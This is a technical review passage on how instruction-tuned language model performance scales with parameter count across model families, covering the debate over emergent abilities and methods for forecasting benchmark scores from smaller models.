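A held-out task has no examples in the tuning data, so the formula for effective data breaks down. With D_F = 0 it gives D_T = 0, as if pretraining had not helped. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this by setting D_F to a single character. For a model the size of GPT-3 pretrained on text, they estimate that pretraining is then equivalent to 370 million characters of Python. This extrapolates their results by about two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data, and they call it speculative. It suggests why size should help on unseen tasks, since D_T still grows as N^0.38 when the tuning data contain almost nothing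 on the target.

Tuning on one target can also damage other abilities that instruction tuning is supposed to extend. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested their models on translating from languages absent from the fine-tuning data, such as Turkish into German. Tuning could help with these closely related tasks, but tuning all the parameters usually weakened the models' ability to learn from examples in the input, and more tuning data often weakened it further. Instruction tuning avoids some of this specialization by mixing tasks. Adding more tasks helps by increasing variety, which a single D_F cannot represent.

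*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to instruction tuning. It uses a scaling law to estimate the loss in each of several domains from an effective amount of data, which includes what transfers from the other domains in the mixture. To fit the law, it varies the amount of data in one domain while holding the rest fixed. Extending the law to unseen tasks would require predicting transfer to a domain with no data of its own, where the law could not be fitted this way.

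Hernandez and colleagues hoped to see work on broader targets and supervised settings. Three years later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues covered supervised tasks but left tuning on many tasks at once for future work.

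## OPT-IML and Flan-T5: why parameter count misleads across model families

A trend in performance with parameter count applies within one model family, meaning models of several sizes that share a design, pretraining text and tuning recipe. Across families, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one. In 2022 Meta tuned its OPT-IML models, with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, on nearly 2,000 tasks, and both scored lower on the MMLU exams than Google's 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5.

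### Three levels of generalization

Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, started from OPT, Meta's family of decoder-only models, whose performance is similar to GPT-3's. They merged eight task collections, including the Tk-Instruct benchmark and the collections behind FLAN and T0, into 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories, and tuned on 1,545 of them. Their tests separate three levels of generalization:

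- Fully held-out tasks come from categories that the tuning data lack, such as textual entailment (judging whether one sentence implies another).
- Partially held-out tasks are new, but the tuning data contain others from the same category, such as question answering.
- Supervised tasks are in the tuning data, and only the test examples are new.

The Tk-Instruct test is fully held out, while ZeroPrompt's sales-call tasks are partially held out. To catch leaks between tuning and test tasks, Iyer and colleagues searched for shared 13-word sequences and checked about 14,000 suspicious pairs by hand. When they raised the number of tuning tasks from 16 to 1,024 at 30 billion parameters, scores improved at both held-out levels but stayed the same on supervised tasks.

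### From 30 billion to 175 billion parameters

Both sizes were tuned on about 2 billion tokens. The scores below are for inputs without worked examples, except in the last two rows. The last three rows come from OPT-IML-Max, a version tuned on all 1,991 tasks.

| Test | Tuned, 30 billion | Tuned, 175 billion | Gain from size | Gain from size in untuned OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language tasks with OPT's own prompts | 66.3 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
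| 12 tasks with T0-style prompts | 48.3 | 53.2 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 15 of FLAN's data sets | 60.9 | 65.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 categories of the Tk-Instruct test | 47.9 | 51.5 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 3 examples | 30.9 | 35.7 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| RAFT, 5 examples | 69.3 | 79.3 | 10.0 | 4.1 |

The larger model has 5.8 times as many parameters, so these gains amount to between 2.5 and 13 points per tenfold increase. On the Tk-Instruct categories, the gain per tenfold increase is 4.7 points without worked examples and 8.5 with two, compared with 10 to 12 for T5. The gain therefore depends on worked examples, as it did in the Tk-Instruct scores, but less strongly.

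The gain also varies with the level of generalization. Among the FLAN data sets, the average score rose by 4.2 points on the 11 fully held-out sets and by 6.7 points on the four partially held-out sets. The partially held-out sets mostly test factual knowledge, such as school science, which may favour a larger model. On Spider, a supervised task of writing database queries, the score rose only from 84.3 to 85.3.

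The larger model did worse on some tests. On CommitmentBank, which asks whether a passage implies a given claim, the smaller tuned model scored 82.1 with OPT's prompts and the larger one scored 69.6. The version used has only 56 questions, so the difference is seven answers. Averaged over T0-style prompts, the larger model led on the same test by 56.4 to 43.2. One of the biggest gains from size, 19 points, came on a dialogue task called MultiWoZ with five worked examples, but tuning had lowered both models' scores there. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 87.6 before tuning and 40.0 after, and the larger tuned model scored 59.0.

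Iyer and colleagues also tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the full collection, so the last three tests have results at three sizes. On MMLU, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters falls from 8.4 points below 30 billion parameters to 3.7 above. It rises from 9.8 to 13.1 on RAFT, a set of practical text-classification tasks, and from 3.2 to 6.3 on BIG-Bench Hard.

### How 3 billion parameters beat 175 billion

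*The Flan Collection* compares these results with Flan-T5, the T5 models that Google tuned on its 2022 collection. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 50.3 on MMLU without worked examples, against 46.3 and 49.1 for the two OPT-IML-Max models. With examples, it scored 52.4 against their 43.2 and 47.1. It also beat the 175-billion-parameter model on BIG-Bench Hard with examples, 39.3 to 35.7.

The models' scores before instruction tuning did not predict this. The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 25.9 on MMLU, about the level of guessing, while the 175-billion-parameter OPT scored 34.2.

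One possible reason is the amount of pretraining text. OPT had about 180 billion unique tokens, or roughly one per parameter for the largest model, while T5 had about a trillion, or more than 300 per parameter for the 3-billion-parameter model. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts that going from 30 billion to 175 billion parameters on OPT's text lowers the loss by only 0.05, half as much as if each model had 20 tokens per parameter. That helps explain why the larger OPT gained so little.

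It does not explain why a 3-billion-parameter model won. The same law predicts a loss of 2.14 for a model of that size trained on a trillion tokens, which is worse than the 2.08 and 2.03 for the two OPT models. The prediction is rough for T5, because its pretraining objective differs from the one used to derive the law. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, also had few tokens per parameter, with 800 billion tokens in total, but still scored 73.5 after tuning.

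The tuning data are a better explanation. *The Flan Collection* tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on four collections. The model's MMLU score without examples was 35.6 with the Tk-Instruct benchmark, 41.4 with FLAN's 2021 data, 46.1 with an extended version of T0's data and 50.3 with the 2022 collection. That 14.7-point range is five times OPT-IML-Max's gain from a 5.8-fold increase in size.

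Two choices by Iyer and colleagues probably lowered their models' scores on this test. They removed inverted tasks, which had been worth 8.6 points to Flan-T5. They also left out tuning inputs with worked examples. Such inputs had added 2 to 3 points on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, but they made the models stop following the required answer format on other tasks. That gain would have put the 175-billion-parameter model ahead of Flan-T5 when tested on MMLU without examples. At 30 billion parameters, changing the proportions of the eight source collections also moved the MMLU validation score between 34.5 and 38.2.

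Architecture may have contributed too. Wang, Roberts and colleagues found that encoder-decoder models like T5 did better after tuning than decoder-only ones in their comparison. No experiment varied these factors one at a time between OPT and T5, and Iyer and colleagues conclude that the gap is difficult to explain.

The slopes differ between families as much as the scores do. The table gives MMLU scores with worked examples after tuning.

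| Family | Pretraining tokens | Smaller model | Larger model | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 1 trillion | 52.4 (3 billion) | 54.9 (11 billion) | 4.4 |
| OPT-IML-Max | 180 billion | 43.2 (30 billion) | 47.1 (175 billion) | 5.1 |
| Flan-PaLM | 800 billion | 59.6 (62 billion) | 73.5 (540 billion) | 14.8 |

A straight line through all six points accounts for only 24 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 97 percent for the five Tk-Instruct models. Size is a poor predictor of a model's score here unless one also knows its family.

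### Gemma 4 and Qwen3

Families released since 2025 provide newer evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for five instruction-tuned models, four of which are dense, meaning they use all their main layers for every token. The models write out their reasoning before they answer. The report's benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

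| Dense model | Parameters | log10(N) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3 billion | 9.36 | 60.0 | 43.4 | 21.9 |
| E4B | 4.5 billion | 9.65 | 69.4 | 58.6 | 33.1 |
| 12B | 12.0 billion | 10.08 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| 31B | 30.7 billion | 10.49 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 74.4 |

Scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard come closest to a straight line against the logarithm of parameter count. A log-linear fit accounts for over 99 percent of the variation and has a slope of 47 points per tenfold increase in parameters, so it would reach 100 at about 110 billion parameters. The slope between successive model sizes does rise, from 38 to 47 to 52. On GPQA Diamond the slope is about 50 for the first two steps and 13 for the last, probably because the scores are approaching a ceiling. On MMLU-Pro it falls from 32 to 18 and then stays near 20.

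The curve's shape also depends on how one counts the parameters of the two smallest models. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, E2B has 5.1 billion parameters in total and E4B has 8 billion. The figures of 2.3 and 4.5 billion leave out large tables used only for lookups. With total counts, the MMLU-Pro slopes become 48, 45 and 20, and the apparent early bend moves to the largest model.

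Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 family also has several dense sizes. On *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test built from statements of knowledge, the models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 23.6, 26.8, 30.8 and 37.3. The relationship is nearly log-linear, and a straight line with a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in parameters accounts for 98 percent of the variation. The points again curve slightly upward, with slopes of 10, 17 and 18 over the three steps.

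The trend disappears on a test of ciphers, logic and counterfactual reasoning. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) lists instruction-tuned Qwen3 scores of 63.1 at 4 billion parameters and 63.8 at 8 billion. The base models of those sizes scored 41.9 and 43.0, and a 14-billion-parameter base model scored 60.6. The instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter score may belong to an updated version. On *Encyclo-K*, an updated reasoning version of that size scored 33.5, more than the original 14-billion-parameter model, so even models with the same family name may not have been trained the same way.

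Very small models can make a trend look steeper than it is. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports that its 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model is prone to loops when it reasons at length, which may keep it from finishing an answer. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, that model scored 44.0 with reasoning and 52.1 without. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 78.6 and 61.2, so the larger model's lead is 34.6 points with reasoning but 9.1 without.

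None of these tests is held out the way the test tasks in the Tk-Instruct experiment were. Google filters benchmark material from its pretraining text, but outsiders do not have a list of the tuning tasks, so they cannot tell which tests resemble those tasks.

### Rising capability per parameter

Family matters partly because newer models do more with each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this as capability density:

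density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to reach the same score. If a 2-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model would, its density, the ratio of effective to actual parameter count, is 3.

To build the reference curve, Xiao and colleagues first trained models of 5 million to 828 million parameters and fitted the loss on test answers as a power law in parameters and tokens. Most of these models scored no better than guessing, so the researchers used larger open models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. They then converted scores into effective sizes by inverting both formulas, with the training text set at a trillion tokens.

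Across 29 open base models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which would be a 12-fold rise in a year. MiniCPM-1, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier. The reference models stop at 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective size of any much bigger model is an extrapolation, which weakens the estimate. Xiao and colleagues also note that the growth rate changes with the benchmarks and the reference family.

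Gemma has improved at a similar pace. Google DeepMind says that E2B roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with a tenth of the parameters. E2B scores higher on competition programming (44.0 to 29.1) but lower on MMLU-Pro (60.0 to 67.6). E2B also reasons before answering, unlike older models of this kind, so the comparison reflects both better parameters and more computation at inference. On a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 39 points, 29 more than the similarly sized Gemma 3. E2B and E4B scored 15 and 19.

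Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, would predict this pattern of reasoning gains without knowledge gains. Li argues that better training can teach a skill with fewer parameters, but that an arbitrary fact, such as the year a small museum opened, takes up storage however good the training is. Li tested 93 open models from 19 developers, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. The percentage of correct answers rose by 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and a line fitted to these results accounted for 91 percent of the variation.

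At a given size, factual recall scores rose by 0.13 points for each month of later release, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the Densing Law implies 1.29. Parameter count therefore does predict factual recall across families, but only loosely. Estimating a model's size from its score is accurate only to within a factor of about three in either direction.

Li's line is straight partly because of how the test was designed. Li sorted the questions by which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped those that a larger model missed and a smaller one got right. The score on each level follows an S-curve, and an average of seven S-curves centred at increasing sizes looks like a straight line. The slope is 7 points per tenfold increase in size at the easiest level, 30 at the fourth, and 2 at the hardest. A test with most of its questions at one level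 would produce a curve. The stronger evidence for Li's argument is that release date had no effect, which the filtering does not obviously explain.

### Total and active parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. They contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count covers every expert, while the active count covers only the parameters that process a given token. Gemma 4's 26B-A4B model has 25.2 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active ones. It uses 8 of its 128 experts at a time, plus one shared expert.

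Gemma 4 26B-A4B doesn't fall on the dense models' curve by either total or active parameter count. E4B has slightly more active parameters but scored 33.1 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, against 64.8 for 26B-A4B. Interpolating between the dense Gemma 4 models on a logarithmic scale gives the size of the dense model that would match 26B-A4B on each test.

| Test | Score of 26B-A4B | Equivalent dense size |
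|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.6 | 23 billion |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 64.8 | 20 billion |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without search | 8.7 | 15 billion |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 14.0 | 8 billion |

The equivalent size is closest to the total parameter count on exam questions and much lower on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests command-line work. On a 2026 mathematics competition it is 29 billion parameters, more than the model has, but this estimate is unreliable because the two largest models score 88 and 89, and small differences near the maximum score can distort it.

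Factual recall depends more on total parameters than on active ones. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, the logarithm of total parameters accounts for 67 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41 percent, as one would expect if facts are spread over all the experts. On *Encyclo-K*, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters scored 31.6, about the level of a dense model with 15 billion, which is between its active and total counts.

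Across model families, a large difference in total parameter count can correspond to little difference in human preference. The Gemma 4 report lists ratings from Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers. Its 31-billion-parameter model has a rating of 1451, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, has 1456. The margins of error overlap. Gemma 3, which is almost the same size as Gemma 4, has 1366, so one generation of training added 85 points, compared with a 5-point difference between two models whose total parameter counts differ 52-fold.

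Coding results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports that the dense Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while the earlier Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored 52.5. The newer model is 15 times smaller by total parameters but 1.6 times larger by active parameters, because only 17 billion of the older model's parameters are active. According to Qwen's release log, the newer model also came out two months later, so its higher score could be due to two months of progress, its additional active parameters, or both.

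## From loss to task scores: can results on unseen tasks be forecast?

Parameter count predicts little across model families, but a developer usually needs only to forecast a larger model's results from those of a few smaller models trained the same way. Such forecasts work well for loss. Task scores are harder to forecast because they have a floor (the score from guessing) and a ceiling, and because the same improvement in loss can produce a large gain on one task and none on another.

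### Straight in the middle, flat at both ends

A score with a floor and a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve when the horizontal axis is log10(N). The most common formula for such a curve is the logistic one:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(-k × (log10(N) - m)))

Here m is the logarithm of the size at which the score reaches 50, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The table shows an invented model family with k = 1 and m = 10, which reaches 50 at 10 billion parameters. The last column gives the values of the straight line that best fits this family's scores at five sizes from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale.

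| Parameters | S-curve | Gain from the row above | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.7 | | -20.2 |
| 100 million | 11.9 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 26.9 | 15.0 | 26.6 |
| 10 billion | 50.0 | 23.1 | 50.0 |
| 100 billion | 73.1 | 23.1 | 73.4 |
| 1 trillion | 88.1 | 15.0 | 96.8 |
| 10 trillion | 95.3 | 7.2 | 120.2 |

The line accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation at the five fitted sizes and is never off by more than 0.6 points, so an experimenter with only those models would reasonably call the trend log-linear. But the line is 8.7 points too high at 1 trillion parameters, and at 10 trillion it gives an impossible score.

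A simple mechanism can produce such a curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a hidden ability that rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale, and a test that counts a question as solved only when the ability passes a threshold, so each question changes from wrong to right at one particular size. If a test has many questions and most of their thresholds lie close together, the share solved follows an S-curve. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the range of sizes, the share rises in a straight line, much as it did in Li's test of factual recall. The shape of a score curve can therefore depend on the mix of questions as well as on the models.

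### Exact answers and apparent jumps

Some task scores seem to jump from near zero as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

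They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly as a power law. The probability of getting one token right is e^(-loss). If an answer has K tokens, the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy = e^(-K × loss)

In the invented example below, the answer has ten tokens and each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss to a third.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
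|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.00 | 37% | 6.3 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 0.33 | 72% | 2.8 | 4% |
| 10 billion | 0.11 | 89% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 100 billion | 0.037 | 96% | 0.4 | 69% |
| 1 trillion | 0.012 | 99% | 0.1 | 88% |

The number of wrong tokens falls smoothly as models grow, with the biggest drops at small sizes. The exact-match score stays near zero and then climbs from 4 to 69 percent over two steps in model size. The smallest model would get about one question in 22,000 right, so it would score zero on an ordinary test.

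Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters matched the formula qualitatively. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy appeared to jump as models grew when the answers were long. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs instead, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

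They also examined BIG-Bench tasks that other researchers had labeled by hand as showing emergent abilities. More than 92 percent of these cases used an all-or-nothing measure, either exact match or multiple choice. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer.

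The Tk-Instruct experiment used ROUGE-L, and a related metric was among the few that showed possible jumps. ROUGE-L scores a one-word label as either 0 or 100, so it works like exact match on classification tasks. A smooth average over 119 tasks can also hide abrupt changes on some of them.

Several later papers dispute the mirage argument. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation, still jumps under continuous measures. It also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to search for jumps, which divides the total gain by the typical step between models. If successive models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the total gain is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is below their threshold, even though the last model does far better than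 the others.

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested continuous measures in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three measures began to improve only when the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value.

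The training run itself can also cause abrupt changes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained on addition with different random seeds fall into separate clusters, even when scored by a continuous measure, the highest loss on any answer token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

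Even where the mirage argument is right, a smooth metric is useful to someone who needs correct answers only if it can be converted back to exact match. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of wrong tokens correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task. It also concluded that even a precise forecast of a related smooth measure would be too noisy after conversion.

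On balance, the scoring rule explains many of the reported jumps but probably not all of them. For forecasting, the most useful part of the argument is the formula, since taking logarithms of both sides gives

-ln(accuracy) = K × loss

If the loss is a power law in the parameter count N, so is -ln(accuracy). A jump in accuracy is therefore predictable in principle, as long as the small models' accuracy is above zero and the test is large enough to measure it.

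### Extrapolating accuracy directly

The best case for extrapolating scores uses the same kind of formula. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted

-log(Q) = A / C^α

where C is the training computation and Q is the accuracy as a fraction. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They chose the formula because it fits S-shaped data, and they offer no mechanism for it. For tasks that require an exact answer, the argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* would supply one.

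Suppose Q is 20 percent at one model size and 40 percent at a size ten times larger. The value of -ln(Q) then falls 43 percent, from 1.61 to 0.92. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase, the next two scores are 59 and 74 percent. A log-linear trend gives 60 and 80 percent, so the forecasts differ by one point at the first step and six at the second.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and forecast the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, from 0.5 points on science questions to 5.6 on grade-school mathematics. In one comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points, while a two-stage method, which forecasts the loss on a benchmark and then converts it into accuracy, was off by more than 4. The two-stage method often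 fitted the small models well, but converting the loss into accuracy magnified errors in the loss.

These models had 20 training tokens per parameter, so computation grew with the square of the parameter count. A 6.7-fold increase in computation is therefore only a 2.6-fold increase in size, from about 7 billion to 17 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, because such results were too noisy to fit. They used only base models and warn that instruction tuning may change the curves.

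### Tasks that scale differently

The main case against extrapolation is that many tasks have no smooth trend to extend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how accuracy depends on pretraining loss. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the rest, it fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to classify.

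They also compared results on ten tasks that two research groups had both tested, and three showed visibly different trends. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which offered a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

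The two sides are partly describing different data. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, trained larger models and excluded scores near chance. Some of the irregular tasks might look regular at larger model sizes, but a forecaster who has only small models cannot tell which tasks.

Multiple-choice scoring adds another irregularity, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the correct option and to the specific wrong options offered. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 30 percent and the most likely wrong option 25 percent, while a larger model gives them 40 and 45 percent. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong.

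Instruction-tuned models show similar differences between tasks. Song, Zhou and colleagues, in *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), collected over 40,000 Chinese instances covering ten abilities, from biology to role-play. They tuned models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on the same number of instances for each ability, from 1 to 1,000. For each ability they fitted a log-linear trend, whose slope α measures how much that ability gains from size. Code generation, biology and history improved clearly with both size and data. Creative writing levelled off after a small amount of data, and ethics and role-play hardly responded to either size or data. Three exam subjects outside the tuning data also differed in how much they gained. The three sizes span less than a fivefold range, so the experiment can compare slopes between abilities but cannot test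 whether the trend is log-linear.

Song and colleagues then tried to predict the slopes with little compute. They tuned separate 7-billion-parameter models on 64 instances of each ability and calculated a "complexity" score, which is higher when an ability has a high test loss and gains little from training on the others. Complexity rose roughly in line with α, although ten abilities is a small sample for testing a formula with adjustable weights.

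The method predicted that novel writing, which was not one of the ten abilities, would be more sensitive to model size than to data, and that logical reasoning would be more sensitive to data. Both predictions were checked on two other model families.

| Model and tuning data | Qwen1.5, novel writing | Qwen1.5, logic | Baichuan2, novel writing | Baichuan2, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2,000 instances | 53 | 26 | 37 | 25 |
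| 7 billion, more data (10,000 for novels, 4,000 for logic) | 52 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| 13 or 14 billion, 2,000 instances | 62 | 34 | 57 | 36 |

The predictions held, but the abilities differed mainly in their response to data. Extra instances did not improve novel writing but added 10 or 11 points in logic, while a larger model helped with both. The gain from size also varied by model family. Baichuan2 gained 20 points on novel writing, or about 74 points per tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, its score would reach 100 at about 50 billion parameters.

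### Forecasts that use more than size

If scores and sizes alone leave the curve uncertain, other measurements can reduce the uncertainty. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small network to continue accuracy curves instead of using a formula. They trained it on 9,504 curves from models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 24 data sets.

The network takes a model's accuracies from the first 20 percent of training and its loss on each of 256,000 tokens, then predicts its accuracy over the remaining 80 percent. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert average loss into accuracy, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss. On model families absent from the training data, including models of up to 12 billion parameters, the logistic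 error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models.

About 90 percent of the improvement came from replacing the logistic formula with a network that uses the accuracy curve so far, and the rest came from the token-level losses. The network also estimates its uncertainty, and its 80 percent ranges contained 77.6 percent of the actual scores. It correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves. Because it needs results from the beginning of the run, a developer can use it to decide whether to continue training a large model but not to predict the model's scores before training starts. Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks.

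Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, forecast a whole training curve from smaller models. They rely on a regularity called scaling collapse. When models share a training recipe and a fixed number of tokens per parameter, their loss curves have the same shape after rescaling. The forecast combines that shape with an ordinary scaling law for the final loss:

loss at progress x = offset + Φ(x) × (final loss - offset)

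Here x is the fraction of training completed, the offset is a constant fitted to the smaller runs, and Φ(x) is the shared shape, which equals 1 at the end of training. If the offset is 1.0 and Φ is 1.4 halfway through, a model with a final loss of 1.5 has a loss of 1.7 at the halfway point. A larger model with a forecast final loss of 1.4 should have a loss of 1.56 at that point.

Bu and colleagues used training runs of models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to forecast the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent. They also applied the method to a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion total parameters, trained with about 130 times as much computation as the largest of the smaller models. They forecast its loss curve with an average error of 0.34 percent, using the smaller runs and the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints. Microsoft had already published the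 law for the final loss, so this mainly tests how well the method forecasts the shape of the curve.

These long-range tests concern loss. For task scores, Bu and colleagues show that the method fits results on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, when they apply a power law to ln(Q / (1 - Q)), where Q is accuracy. This transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so the fitted curve can be S-shaped in the original score. The fit does not establish that a 130-fold extrapolation would work for HellaSwag or for a task outside the tuning data.

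Neither method solves the problem of small models that score zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by giving models part of the solution. One version shows the opening of a worked solution, another hides some of its words, and a third lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token. They fit one S-curve to size and help together:

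accuracy = max(F, L + (A - L) × S(b × C + h × H + c))

S is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(-z)) for an input z. C is the logarithm of training computation or parameter count, and H is the amount of help, with 0 for the original test. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and F is the score of models that fail the test. If b is 2 and h is 8, raising H by 0.25 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training computation or parameter count. Scores with help can therefore be used to estimate how accuracy changes with size, even if every model scores zero without it. Setting H to 0 then gives the forecast for the original test.

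Van Adrichem and colleagues used base models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the grade-school mathematics score of one trained with 10^23. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. The forecast from an S-curve fitted to the scores without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

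They also tested forecasts based on parameter count for families of instruction-tuned models. The ordinary curve, fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100 percent on competition mathematics, but it scored 12 percent. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all their families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The main comparisons use families in which some models score zero and others do not, which gives an ordinary fit little information.

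Hinted forecasts need extensive measurement and worked solutions, which many tasks lack. For the grade-school test, using several training runs at each model size cut the average error from 10.2 points to 3.3. Some of the remaining error may come from differences in how developers trained the models, since most released model families were not built as controlled experiments on size.

| Study | Main inputs | Forecast | Reach | Error |
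|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores of smaller models | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the computation | 2.0 points on average |
| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of the same run, plus other runs | Accuracy on 66 tasks | Remaining 80% of training | 2.0 points on average |
| Bu and colleagues | Smaller runs and 3 early checkpoints | Loss curve | About 130 times the computation | 0.34% on average |
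| van Adrichem and colleagues | Scores of smaller models with hints | Accuracy without hints | 1,000 times the computation in one test | Within 3 points in that test; median 4.3 overall |

### What a forecaster can infer from a log-linear fit

The five Tk-Instruct models scored between 25 and 73 percent of the way from the score for copying an example (28.5) to the estimated ceiling (74.3), which is where an S-curve is hardest to distinguish from a straight line. A logistic curve with these limits fits the scores slightly better than a straight line, with a summed squared error of about 7 compared with 10. Each has two fitted constants.

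| Parameters | Times the largest Tk-Instruct model | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 2.7 | 65 | 64 |
| 100 billion | 9 | 70 | 68 |
| 1 trillion | 91 | 80 | 71 |

The choice between the line and the S-curve hardly affects the forecast for 30 billion parameters, and at 100 billion the two forecasts differ by about as much as the uncertainty in the largest model's score. At 1 trillion, the line exceeds the estimated ceiling, which the S-curve cannot do. The S-curve forecast is not reliable either, because a higher ceiling would move it closer to the line.

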